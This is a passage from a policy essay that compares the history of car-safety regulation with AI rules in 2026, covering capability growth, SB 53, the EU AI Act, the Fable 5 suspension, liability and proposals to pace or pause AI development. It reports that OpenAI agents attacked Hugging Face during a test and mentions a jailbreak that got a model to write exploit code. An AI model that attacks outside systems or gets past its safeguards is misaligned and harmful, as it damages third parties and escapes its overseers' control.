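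But not every doubling represents the same progress. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that tasks of 2 to 30 minutes are almost equally hard for AI. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though each is a tenfold increase. Some of the earlier growth was less impressive than the chart suggests, and by the same reasoning recent growth was harder to achieve.

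In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the technology writer Ramez Naam (2026) says he thinks the chart misleads people about real work. He compared extrapolations of METR's trend with data that OpenAI and Google published about their own use of AI. The extrapolation for September 2026 gave a task length of 26.7 hours at 80 per cent reliability. That is 133 times OpenAI's internal estimate of roughly 12 minutes and 177 times Google's of roughly 9 minutes. For the same models, the gap shrinks to 33 times at OpenAI and 41 times at Google. OpenAI's internal figure also grew much more slowly between June and October than the extrapolations predicted. Naam acknowledges objections, including that some of the internal tasks may have been impossible and that Anthropic, which has not published comparable data, may be well ahead.

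His criticism is strong for research and office work, where instructions are vague and nobody can check the result automatically. It is weaker for hacking, because an attack on software either works or fails, much like a task in METR's set, and an attacker who can try again does not need 80 per cent reliability.

### The falling price of a given ability

Price affects how many people can afford to use AI dangerously. Epoch AI estimated in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (September 2026) that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score has been falling about 13-fold a year, or halving roughly every three and a quarter months. At that rate, a criminal operation that needs $100,000 of computing today would need about $7,700 next year, $590 the year after, and $46 the year after that.

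How fast the cost falls varies widely by ability. *The Price of Progress* (2025) cites one set of estimates that ranges from 10-fold to 1,000-fold a year. In another set it cites, the cost fell 24.5-fold a year on one mathematics test and 3.23-fold on a harder one. At 3.23-fold a year, the $100,000 operation would still cost about $3,000 after three years.

Cheaper models also spread beyond the companies that made them. In a review of its 2025 findings, Epoch AI reported that the best open models that run on a consumer graphics card trail the frontier by a year or less. If a rule on a frontier model's abilities takes two years to arrive, people may already have similar abilities on their own computers.

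### Forecasters who expected too little

Lawmakers could compensate for slow procedures by starting early, but they would need to know what is coming. Benjamin Todd, who co-founded the careers charity 80,000 Hours, checked 18 months of AI forecasts against events in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026). He found that superforecasters and the public underestimated progress the most, and that AI experts also underestimated it, but by less. Only the leaders of AI companies tended to overestimate it. What they predicted within six months usually happened within six to 18 months.

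Todd also scored his own August 2025 prediction that AI would solve 32 per cent of FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026. Models solved 40 per cent by the end of 2025 and 94 per cent by September 2026. Most forecasters expected METR's 80 per cent horizon to reach three hours by the end of 2026, and it did in April. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median forecast for when AI would solve a famous open problem in mathematics, such as a Millennium Prize problem, was about 2054. AI seems to have solved one such problem in September 2026, and by October it had solved hundreds of other important open problems.

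Other reviews have found forecasts more accurate. Epoch AI examined a survey of predictions for 2025 and found that most of the median answers were close. For example, the median forecast for FrontierMath was 40 per cent and the result was 40.7. The one large miss was in hacking, a capability that people planning safeguards need to anticipate. Models beat the median forecast on Cybench, a hacking test, by 20 percentage points.

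Forecasts can also overestimate how fast AI will progress. AI 2027, a scenario published in 2025, described a very rapid rise to superintelligence. *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions*, by two of the scenario's writers (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026), found that measured progress had run at about 65 per cent of the scenario's pace. They later raised that figure to about 75 per cent.

Even a specialist's forecast of AI progress can go out of date within two months. In January 2026, when the longest 50 per cent horizon was about five hours, Ajeya Cotra, who studies the pace of AI and now works at METR, predicted that it would reach about 24 hours by the end of the year. Less than two months later, after METR estimated Claude Opus 4.6's horizon at about 12 hours, she called her forecast much too conservative in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026). METR's estimate was very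 uncertain, with a plausible range of 5.3 to 66 hours.

### Nine years of doubling

About nine years passed between Volvo's introduction of the three-point belt and the federal requirement for belts in new cars. If a quantity doubles every *T* months, it grows by a factor of 2^(*D*/*T*) over a delay of *D* months. The table applies this formula to delays of nine years and one year.

| What grows | Doubling time | Growth in nine years | Growth in one year |
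|---|---|---|---|
| US road traffic since 1966 | 32 years | 1.2-fold | 1.02-fold |
| US road traffic, 1921–1966 | 11 years | 1.8-fold | 1.07-fold |
| A quantity that doubles yearly | 12 months | 512-fold | 2-fold |
| METR's horizon, 2019–2025 | 7 months | about 44,000-fold | 3.3-fold |
| A quantity that doubles twice a year | 6 months | about 260,000-fold | 4-fold |
| METR's horizon, recent estimate | 4 months | about 134 million-fold | 8-fold |

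The nine-year figures for AI are extrapolations, not forecasts. If a 12-hour horizon doubled every year for nine years, it would reach about 6,100 hours, or three years of full-time work. If it doubled every six months, it would reach about 1,500 working years, and it is hard to say what a single task of that length would be. The spending behind this growth can't keep growing at its present rate for nine years. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* reports that Anthropic's spending on computing is growing fourfold a year and was close to $40 billion a year in the third quarter of 2026. Three more years at that rate would bring it to over $2.5 trillion, roughly 8 per cent of current American GDP.

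To keep the hazard from doubling before a fix is in use, regulators have to notice the problem, find the fix and get it into use within one doubling time. Regulators of cars had at least 11 years to do this. If METR's horizon is the right measure, regulators of AI have between four and seven months. If they can tolerate a tenfold increase, they have about 3.3 doubling times, or between 13 and 23 months.

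### Why doubling a score does not double the harm

These limits would apply directly only if harm grew in proportion to ability, and it may not. If harm grew as the square root of ability, for example, a 512-fold increase in ability would increase harm only about 23-fold. Stealing money or making a pathogen also requires accomplices, materials and luck, and a better model does not fully supply any of them. Defenders can also use the same model to repair their software.

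Harm can also grow faster than ability. A model that completes nine of the ten steps in an attack may be nearly useless to somebody who cannot do the tenth. If the next model scores only slightly higher but completes all ten, that person's attack succeeds, and nobody could have predicted the jump by extending a smooth curve from earlier harm.

Even if an agent's small chance of doing something harmful at each action stays the same, it is more likely to do harm over a long job than a short one, just as an attacker is more likely to succeed with more attempts. A developer who gives agents longer jobs must therefore make each action safer to keep the risk per job from rising.

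### Safeguards built for a chatbot

A filter on requests and answers suits a chatbot, which does harm mostly through what it writes. Such a filter would have had little to catch in the break-in at Hugging Face, where nobody asked for an attack and the agents coordinated by messaging one another. Protection against agents requires limits on which computers they can reach, separate permissions for risky actions, and someone to watch the logs.

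Car standards faced a similar problem only when driverless cars arrived. Much of the federal rule on occupant protection assumed that every car had a driver's seat and a steering wheel. In 2022, more than fifty years after the first standards, NHTSA had to revise the rule for vehicles that have neither.

The European Commission's first draft of the AI Act, in April 2021, sorted AI systems mainly by intended use, such as hiring staff or scoring credit. ChatGPT came out less than two years later, in November 2022, and had no single intended use, so lawmakers added a separate set of duties for general-purpose models before passing the bill. Those duties only partly settle questions that have since come up about agents, such as who is responsible when one company's agent damages another company's systems.

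### How long recent AI rules took

Some AI rules have arrived much faster than the seat belt requirement. The closest comparison is the time between a safeguard's first use and the law requiring it. In September 2023 Anthropic published a safety framework, a document setting out which dangerous abilities it would test for and what it would do if it found them. California made such frameworks compulsory for the largest developers through SB 53, which Governor Newsom signed on 29 September 2025 and which took effect on 1 January 2026. He had vetoed an earlier AI safety bill, SB 1047, a year before signing SB 53.

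| Rule | Start of the clock | In force | Delay | Growth at a seven-month doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | First safety framework, September 2023 | January 2026 | 27 months | 15-fold |
| EU duties for general-purpose models | Release of ChatGPT, November 2022 | August 2025 | 32 months | 24-fold |

Both delays were about a quarter to a third of the nine years that seat belts took, but the time horizon grew far more during each of them than American traffic has grown since 1966. California's delay falls to six and a half months if it is counted from June 2025, when the report that Newsom commissioned came out, until SB 53 took effect. In that time the horizon would have grown 1.9-fold at a seven-month doubling time, just inside the limit of two, and about threefold at a four-month doubling time.

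SB 53 could move quickly partly because it requires less than a crash standard does. A developer must publish its framework, follow it, and report critical safety incidents to the state, usually within 15 days. The law does not set a minimum level of protection. A similar car law would have required each manufacturer to publish a plan for protecting passengers but let the manufacturer decide whether to include seat belts.

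Developers can also act before any law requires it. A company that finds a new danger in testing can build a filter for it before release, so its own customers don't have to wait for that protection. This is an advantage over cars, but only for dangers that the company recognises and chooses to address.

### Whether slow adoption leaves time

Narayanan and Kapoor would object that the delay should be measured from when people adopt a technology in earnest, and that adoption takes far longer than invention. The evidence on the economy partly supports them. Todd reports that people used AI for only 5.7 per cent of work tasks at the end of 2025, though that was more than the 4 per cent most forecasters expected. AI has had no large effect on employment or GDP so far, as most forecasters predicted. A delay of two or three years may well be acceptable for rules on AI in hospitals or courts.

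Attackers can adopt a new AI model faster than a hospital can. A hospital has to train staff, satisfy regulators and buy insurance before it relies on the model, whereas a criminal needs only an account or a downloaded copy. Development can also be dangerous before a model has any customers. Slow adoption is therefore a good reason to expect rules to arrive in time for ordinary uses, but not for hacking or for agents that escape from a test.

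### AI in safety work

The models that increase the hazard can also help people find fixes. Hugging Face used a language model to sort its security alerts, and researchers used AI to find flaws in PHP before attackers did. If AI speeds up safety research as much as it speeds up research on more capable models, the two effects can cancel out.

There is good evidence that AI greatly speeds up some kinds of research. *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (METR, 2026), a pilot study, randomly assigned participants to Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Claude Fable 5 and gave them eight hours to make a model-training program run faster. The Fable 5 group took about 4.4 hours to match the Opus 4.6 group's eight-hour result, a 1.8-fold speedup from changing the model. A separate METR assessment found that AI might be doubling the pace of AI progress at Anthropic, though Anthropic had much of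 the evidence removed before publication. Tom Davidson, who studies the automation of AI research, wrote in *Updates from METR report* (2026) that this rules out the strongest version of the view that a shortage of computing power would hold such gains back, though he still thinks a shortage could slow them later.

Safety research may gain less, because reinforcement learning works best where a computer can check the answer, such as how fast a program runs. Much safety work lacks such a check, since the question is often whether a test measures the right thing. Newsroom America reports that when METR asked models to design new evaluations, its staff considered none of the designs useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. They are more helpful for finding software flaws, where success is easy to confirm.

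Even if AI sped up both kinds of research equally, the legal steps would take as long as before. Suppose a fix takes four months of research and four months of hearings and notice periods, while the hazard doubles every eight months. The hazard doubles once before the fix arrives. If AI makes all research twice as fast, the fix takes two months of research and the same four months of procedure, but the hazard doubles every four months, so it grows 2.8-fold in those six months.

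A standing duty keeps pace with new models because it avoids repeating those legal steps for each one. Under SB 53, a developer must publish a report on a new frontier model, including its assessments of catastrophic risk, by the day it releases the model. However, the assessments can cover only the dangers that somebody has already thought to test for.

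## Stopping, slowing and recalling without ending development

A developer can publish its risk assessment by the day of release, as California's SB 53 requires, and still release a dangerous model. The sixth condition is that someone can compel makers to fix a product or take it off the market. Governments gained several such powers over carmakers and used them often. As cars became safer, regulators repeatedly stopped particular cars while the industry carried on.

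### Powers over a defective car

The 1966 Act required American carmakers to tell owners about any safety defect they found. Since Congress amended the law in 1974, they have also had to repair the car for free, replace it or refund the price. Makers start most recalls themselves. If one refuses, NHTSA can investigate, hear the maker's objections, order a recall and defend the order in court. Dealers may not hand over a new car under recall until it is fixed. Large rental companies have faced a similar rule since 2016, but federal law still lets dealers sell used cars with unrepaired defects.

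Recalls are slow when millions of people already own the product. The Japanese supplier Takata made airbags whose propellant decayed in heat and humidity, and some exploded and sprayed metal at the driver. Honda began recalling cars with these airbags in 2008. American recalls grew to cover about 67 million airbags, and the explosions killed at least 28 people in the United States. When Takata went bankrupt in 2017, many owners were still waiting for parts. Ordinary recalls also leave many cars unrepaired. The US Government Accountability Office found in 2011 that makers had fixed about 65 per cent of recalled vehicles on average.

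Regulators in the United States and Europe check new car models at different points. In the United States, a maker certifies for itself that a car meets the federal safety standards and may then sell it. NHTSA later buys some cars from dealers and tests them. In the European Union, a maker needs type approval before anyone can register a car of a new model. To grant it, a national authority checks test results for samples of the model and the maker's arrangements for building every car the same way.

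Requiring approval before sale has not stopped Europeans from building cars. The EU has fewer than half as many road deaths per head as the United States, though Europeans also drive less. But approval is less useful when the test is weak. Volkswagen's diesels passed the European test, and about 8.5 million of the 11 million cars with the cheating software were in Europe. American emissions law, unlike American safety law, also requires approval before sale, so regulators could put pressure on Volkswagen by withholding approval.

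### Larsen v. General Motors

Carmakers also faced lawsuits from people their designs had injured. In 1964 Erling Larsen was driving a Chevrolet Corvair in Michigan when a head-on collision pushed the steering column back into his head. He sued General Motors, claiming that the car's design had made his injuries worse, not that it had caused the crash. The company replied that it had no duty to build a car that was safe in a crash, and the trial court agreed. A federal appeals court had taken the same view in 1966, in *Evans v. General Motors*, reasoning that a car's intended purpose does not include colliding with other objects.

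In March 1968 the Eighth Circuit appeals court decided *Larsen v. General Motors* the other way. The judges reasoned that although cars are not made to crash, crashes are frequent and any maker can foresee them. A maker must therefore take reasonable care that its design does not expose people to an unreasonable risk of injury in a crash. It need not build an accident-proof car, and it pays only for the injury beyond what a sound design would have allowed. Most other courts followed, and the court that had decided *Evans* overruled it in 1977.

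The reasoning in *Larsen* applies fairly well to the misuse of AI. Developers don't intend their models to help anyone break into a hospital's network, but they can foresee that somebody will try. A court that followed *Larsen* would ask whether the developer had taken reasonable care to limit the damage. The developer's share of that damage would be harder to work out than the carmaker's. Engineers can estimate how much less a better steering column would have hurt Larsen, but a hacker might have done the same damage with a different model.

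### The red flag and the speed governor

Recalls, approvals and lawsuits deal with faults in a particular product. Two early measures tried to limit what the machine could do at all.

Britain's Locomotive Act of 1865, known as the Red Flag law, was written for heavy steam engines, twenty years before the first petrol cars. It limited them to four miles an hour in the country and two in towns. Each needed a crew of at least three, one of whom had to walk at least 60 yards in front with a red flag. Parliament dropped the compulsory flag in 1878, but the speed limits and the requirement that someone walk in front remained until 1896, when a new act exempted light vehicles and let them travel at up to 14 miles an hour.

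By then French and German makers had been selling cars for several years, and Britain had hardly any car industry. Critics of regulation often blame the Act, and it probably deserves some of the blame, though British investors and landowners also had reasons to prefer railways and horses. Engineers in France and Germany went on developing cars while the law held them back in Britain.

In 1923, about 42,000 people in Cincinnati signed a petition to require every car in the city to have a governor, a device that would cut the engine at 25 miles an hour. Car dealers and motoring clubs campaigned hard against the proposal, and voters rejected it by a wide margin that November. In *Fighting Traffic* (2008), the historian Peter Norton describes how the threat pushed the industry to organise and to blame reckless driving rather than the speed of cars.

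Limits on vehicles themselves came back much later, in milder forms. Heavy lorries in the EU have had speed limiters since the 1990s. Since July 2024, every new car sold there has needed a system that detects the speed limit and warns drivers who exceed it, but drivers can override the system.

### Nineteen days without Fable 5

In June 2026 the US government restricted two AI models in roughly the way NHTSA recalls a car, but much faster. Anthropic had released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June. They share the same underlying model, but Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards and went only to vetted partners. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the company received an export control order on 12 June that barred all foreign nationals from both models, including its own foreign employees. Anthropic could not reliably check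 users' nationality, so it switched the models off for everyone.

Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) gives the cause. Amazon researchers had found a technique that bypassed Fable 5's safeguards and got the model to identify several software flaws and, in one case, write code showing how to exploit the flaw. Anthropic tested weaker models and found they could do the same. It still trained a new filter that blocks the technique in over 99 per cent of cases, but also blocks harmless programming requests more often. US government researchers tested both the old and new safeguards.

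The government let a group of American organisations back onto Mythos 5 on 26 June and lifted the controls on 30 June. Cyber Security News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026) quotes the Commerce Secretary's letter telling Anthropic that it no longer needed a licence. Access returned on 1 July, 19 days after the order, though published counts range from two weeks to twenty days. Bove's *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (2026) adds that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, had reportedly resisted requests to withdraw Fable 5 voluntarily. Sobhan's *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (2026) reports that the government also asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to vetted partners.

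Someone can therefore compel a fix to a model that an American company runs on its own computers. The order took effect within hours and reached every user, whereas the Takata recalls took years and missed many cars. The order left Anthropic's other models on sale and did not forbid the company to train new ones. But it would have done little about an open-weight model that people had already downloaded.

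The procedure was much worse than the one for cars, where NHTSA has to give its reasons and listen to the maker before it orders a recall. Anthropic complained that the letter contained no details of the danger, and that applying the same standard to everyone would in effect halt all new releases of frontier models. The company had a commercial interest in saying so, but it accepted that governments should be able to block unsafe releases through a process that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". If officials can act without evidence, they may catch a real danger early, but developers can't learn from their decisions what standard they have to meet.

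### Voluntary tests and compulsory reports

Ten days before that order, on 2 June, the same government had set up what the law firm Mayer Brown (2026) calls a voluntary framework for the secure release of frontier models. President Trump's executive order creating it, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026), rejects "overly burdensome regulation" in its opening paragraph.

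Participating developers give the government early access to a model for testing. According to BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), a draft from May allowed up to 90 days of access before the developer released the model to other trusted partners, some industry officials wanted 14, and the signed order allows up to 30. This is weaker than either system for cars because the order sets no standard that a model must meet. An American carmaker tests its own cars, but it breaks the law if it sells one that does not meet safety standards.

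The European Union has gone further on paper. Its AI Act introduces the relevant duties and powers in stages.

| Date | What begins |
|---|---|
| August 2025 | Developers of the most capable general-purpose models must assess serious risks and report serious incidents |
| August 2026 | The European Commission can enforce these duties, with fines of up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover |
| August 2027 | The duties extend to models that were on the market before August 2025 |
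| December 2027 | Providers of high-risk systems, such as those for hiring staff, must report serious incidents |

Companies that signed the EU's Code of Practice agreed to file a first report within two days of a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five days of a serious cybersecurity breach and ten days of a death. The EU's AI Act also lets the Commission require a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a general-purpose model. This power is the closest legal equivalent to a car recall anywhere, but by December 2026 the Commission had held it for only four months.

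On 16 November 2026, California sued OpenAI over its agents' attack on Hugging Face, alleging that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards (*California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI without safeguards*, Los Angeles Times, November 2026). The suit emphasizes foreseeability, as *Larsen* did, but *Larsen* involved a customer injured by a product on sale, while this damage came from an internal test. No court has ruled yet, so the suit shows only that a state is willing to bring such a case.

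Amodei argues that complying with AI regulations should not protect a company from this kind of liability, but that lawsuits alone won't ensure safety (quoted in Mowshowitz, 2026, *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*). Mowshowitz, who is usually more critical of Anthropic, agrees on both points. The threat of damages deters a company that expects to survive and pay them. Takata's bankruptcy shows that a company can cause more harm than it can pay for, and the worst harms from AI would be more than any company could cover.

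### Who asked for a slowdown in 2026

Each of these powers applies to a single product or company. In the summer of 2026, people inside and outside the industry began to ask for broader measures.

More than 200 academics, innovators and Nobel laureates signed a declaration in Rome on 16 July, at the end of a three-day meeting on AI and nuclear war, according to Catholic World Report's *Echoing Pope Leo XIV, experts sign Rome declaration on limits for AI* (2026). The declaration, the Global Nobel Laureates Assembly's *Humanity at the Threshold* (2026), calls on governments and companies to "enable coordinated slowdown of frontier AI development" by setting up shared means of verification and evaluation. It also opposes fully automated recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build their own successors, unless people can monitor such systems and halt them if necessary. It does not call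 for a halt to AI development.

In the same month, 1,386 employees of frontier AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development, but left open when anyone should use them. They explained that each company and country is under intense pressure not to slow down alone.

The attack on Hugging Face shook OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that the attack forced OpenAI to pause its own model training, and that Altman then said the industry might "have to pace the rate of AI development" so that society had time to prepare. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, told Fortune (2026) that temporary changes of pace were a good first step but the industry needed predictable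 pacing that outsiders could verify.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published in September, Amodei (2026) gave two reasons for changing his mind about the speed of AI development. First, AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer because it was helping to build its successors. Second, the Hugging Face attack suggested to him what more capable agents might do. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a swarm of such agents might be able to take over the entire internet, potentially causing hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

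Amodei thinks the proposed pause of 2023 made little sense because researchers could not have used the time well. Models then were too weak to deceive anyone or act on their own, so studying their alignment was like studying human psychology with experiments on bacteria. Today's models give researchers plenty to study, and he believes that an extra year or two spent on alignment could greatly reduce the risk. He proposed three steps:

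1. Each company gives independent evaluators the same kind of access as employees, so that they can check whether it keeps its promises.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, with government help where the law would otherwise prevent such an agreement.
3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones.

Anthropic immediately committed to the first step. *‘All Together Now’ in AI. Anthropic, OpenAI & Elon’s ‘Blip 3.0’* (Parekh, 2026) reports that by that Saturday night the heads of OpenAI, xAI and Google DeepMind had publicly agreed, including Altman and Elon Musk, who are usually opposed. Jensen Huang, who runs the chip maker Nvidia, had disagreed two days earlier, and Parekh sides with him. A slowdown would make buying Nvidia's chips less urgent, which is a reason to examine Huang's view carefully but not to reject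 it. The companies that agreed had interests too, since a joint slowdown would spare each of them the disadvantage of slowing down alone.

The US government did not take up the idea. On 29 September Trump and six AI companies signed an accord on "super intelligence" at the White House. The companies promised internal controls, audits and board oversight, according to Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." The accord is not legally binding, according to Kanchwala (2026), in *Which Tech Leaders Signed The Voluntary Super Intelligence Accord*.

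Dave Karpf, who studies technology and politics, had already criticized self-policing in *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026). Amodei had compared his embedded evaluators to the supervisors who work inside banks, and Karpf replied that bank supervisors have an effect only because the government can impose serious penalties. He also observed that Amodei was not worried enough to delay Anthropic's sale of shares. The history of cars supports Karpf on penalties. Carmakers added some safety features voluntarily, but they resisted the airbag until Congress required it.

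### A delay of six weeks and a wait of 14 days

In a second essay, published on 30 November, Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed the pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*). He writes that the company wanted better alignment and better security for the model's weights, and that no incident had prompted the decision (quoted in StanislavKrym, 2026, *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*). He calls six weeks very substantial in a race where the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

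*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) also outlines a law that would require risk assessments, outside testing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on AI that improves AI, and measures to pace the frontier as a whole. Under the speed limit, a company that had trained a significantly more capable model would have to wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days, before using it to improve later models. Anthropic will wait 14 days as an experiment. The rule would limit how soon a more capable model follows, unlike the governor that Cincinnati rejected, which would have capped what a car could do.

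The AI Futures Project, the group behind the AI 2027 scenario, estimated how much time these measures would gain. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, reports that the six-week delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, though he thinks this estimate is slightly too low. The gain is small because Anthropic's researchers keep improving their methods during the delay, so the training run starts later but progresses faster.

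A waiting period gains more time because it applies to every new model. In *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, Gould and Bostock (2026) used the same group's model of AI progress to estimate how much a waiting period would delay superintelligence. The other two columns give Lifland's medians.

| Waiting period | Delay to full automation of AI research | Delay to automation of nearly all white-collar work | Delay to superintelligence |
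|---|---|---|---|
| 14 days | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks | 37 days |
| 60 to 90 days (60 in the last column) | About 2 months | 3.5 to 5 months | 126 days |

All these figures depend on one model of how AI progress might speed up, so the two analyses don't confirm each other, but they are still useful for comparing the measures. A 60-day wait gains about a third of a year (126 days), far less than the year or two that Amodei hoped for, because researchers can keep working with the previous model, which is nearly as good. At METR's recent doubling time of four months, that gain is about one doubling of the time horizon.

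Parekh noted in a later newsletter that Anthropic's shares rose about 8 per cent in early trading on the announcement. One morning's trading is weak evidence, but it counts a little against the belief that no company can afford to slow down at all.

### The case for a pause or a halt

Lifland thinks these measures help but are far too small. He argues that nobody is within a year or two of knowing, with high confidence, how to align superintelligent AI, and that making the risk very small would take many years. He wants the United States to pause AI research and development as soon as possible, to gain time and show China that it is serious. It would then negotiate an international slowdown. If the talks failed and China was determined to race, he would have the United States resume development as slowly as it could without losing the race.

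The argument for stopping is strongest when it combines three claims. Some AI failures may be unrecoverable, in which case adding safeguards afterwards would not help. Researchers can't yet predict how a much more capable model will behave. And more time would now be useful, as Amodei himself argues, because current models show researchers what can go wrong. If all three claims are true, developers take a risk with each new generation of models that they could have reduced by waiting.

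Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, compares AI development to driving at 90 km/h in thick fog, somewhere near the edge of the Grand Canyon. Slowing to 50 would not remove the danger, and he thinks Amodei's actual offer amounts to slowing to 85. He writes, "You need to stop the car!" The analogy holds if there is an edge and nobody can see it. But if each model teaches researchers something about the next, the fog thins along the way, and moving forward slowly may be reasonable. The analogy also leaves out other AI developers.

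A pause would be easier to enforce on AI than on most technologies, at least for now. In 1900, no government could have watched every workshop where somebody might build a better car engine. Frontier AI models are trained on specialised chips that come from a few manufacturers and fill buildings that use as much power as a town, so inspectors could count the chips and check what the largest sites were doing.

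### The case against

Amodei calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". He does not want authoritarian states to build powerful AI first, he expects great benefits from it, and he believes developers can build it safely. He adds that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that they could not.

The first of these reasons is the hardest to answer. He puts the American lead over Chinese models at rarely more than 6 to 12 months, so a two-year pause in the United States alone would outlast it. Lifland agrees that the lead is short, but concludes from this that an agreement with China is necessary. They disagree mainly about how many years alignment will take and whether China would accept a deal that inspectors could verify. Neither question has a good answer yet. An account published by Fudan University in Shanghai describes a proposal for a conditional pause,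 in which leading laboratories in several countries would stop together, subject to verification. According to the account, a laboratory that stopped alone would fall behind without making anyone much safer.

Anthropic has suggested a global mechanism to slow or even pause development, loosely modelled on nuclear missile treaties. Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren’t convinced* quotes the mathematician Noah Giansiracusa, who doubts that the call is genuine and thinks Amodei wants to go "full speed ahead". The later six-week delay is some evidence against Giansiracusa's view, though not much if it gains only two or three days.

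The benefits lost to a pause could be very large. Amodei, whose father died of a disease that became curable a few years later, thinks AI could cure most major diseases within 5 to 10 years. If a two-year pause delayed medical advances that would save a million lives a year, about two million people would die who could have been saved. With about eight billion people alive, the pause would have to lower the chance of human extinction by roughly 0.025 percentage points to save as many lives as it lost, on average. If the advances would save 20 million lives a year, about a third of all deaths, it would have to lower that chance by 0.5 points.

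The superforecasters in the 2022 tournament put the risk of extinction from AI by 2100 at 0.38 per cent. On their figure, the pause with the higher death toll would cause more deaths than it prevented even if it removed all of the danger. On the AI experts' figure of 3 per cent, it would have to remove a sixth of the danger to break even. These calculations count only people alive today, and someone who also counts future generations would accept a much longer delay. They also assume that the pause works, but one that bound only careful developers might cause as many deaths without reducing the risk.

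Enforcement would get harder with time. If the price of a given ability keeps falling, a model that needs a giant data centre today may need a much smaller one in a few years, and inspectors would have to watch many more sites. Chips and training methods would also improve during a pause, so progress might jump when it ended. These problems are worse for a halt, because governments would have to keep enforcing it with no planned end. The US government has shown no interest in either, and Gates, who would probably support a credible global slowdown, does not expect one.

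### Where the car precedent runs out

Set beside the car's history, the measures people proposed or took for AI in 2026 have precedents of very different strength.

| Step | Precedent in cars | AI counterpart in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Withdraw one product until it is fixed | Strong: recalls and the ban on selling defective new cars | The order on Fable 5 and Mythos 5 |
| Stop one company from operating | Strong: the suspension of Cruise | None so far |
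| Require approval before sale | Strong in Europe | Voluntary testing in the United States |
| Make the maker pay for unsafe design | Strong since *Larsen* | California's suit, not yet decided |
| Limit what the product can do | Weak: voters rejected governors, and limiters came decades later for some vehicles | Training models to refuse, or leaving out hacking material |
| Slow the whole field | Weak: the Red Flag law, in one country | Amodei's proposed waiting period |
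| Halt the whole field | None for the sake of safety | Proposals only |

The strong precedents show that a government can stop a product, and even a company, without ending an industry. The history of cars therefore supports withdrawals and compulsory approval for AI. It is a poor precedent for halting AI development, but that does not show a halt would be wrong, because AI might kill people on another continent and a car could not.

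Biology has a better precedent for a pause. In 1974 leading scientists asked their colleagues to put off certain experiments with recombinant DNA, which combines genes from different organisms. Researchers generally complied, and in February 1975 they met at Asilomar in California and agreed on safety rules that allowed most of the work to resume. The pause was voluntary, lasted less than a year and involved a small community of researchers, most of whom had no shareholders or rival country to worry about.

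Car law offers little guidance on the period before a product goes on sale. An experimental car on a test track endangers its driver and perhaps a few engineers, so regulators could wait until the maker wanted to sell it. But OpenAI's agents attacked another company during a test. Amodei's outline, in a passage that Lifland quotes, therefore goes further than car regulators have needed to and says that a government should be able to block the training and internal use of a frontier model as well as its release.
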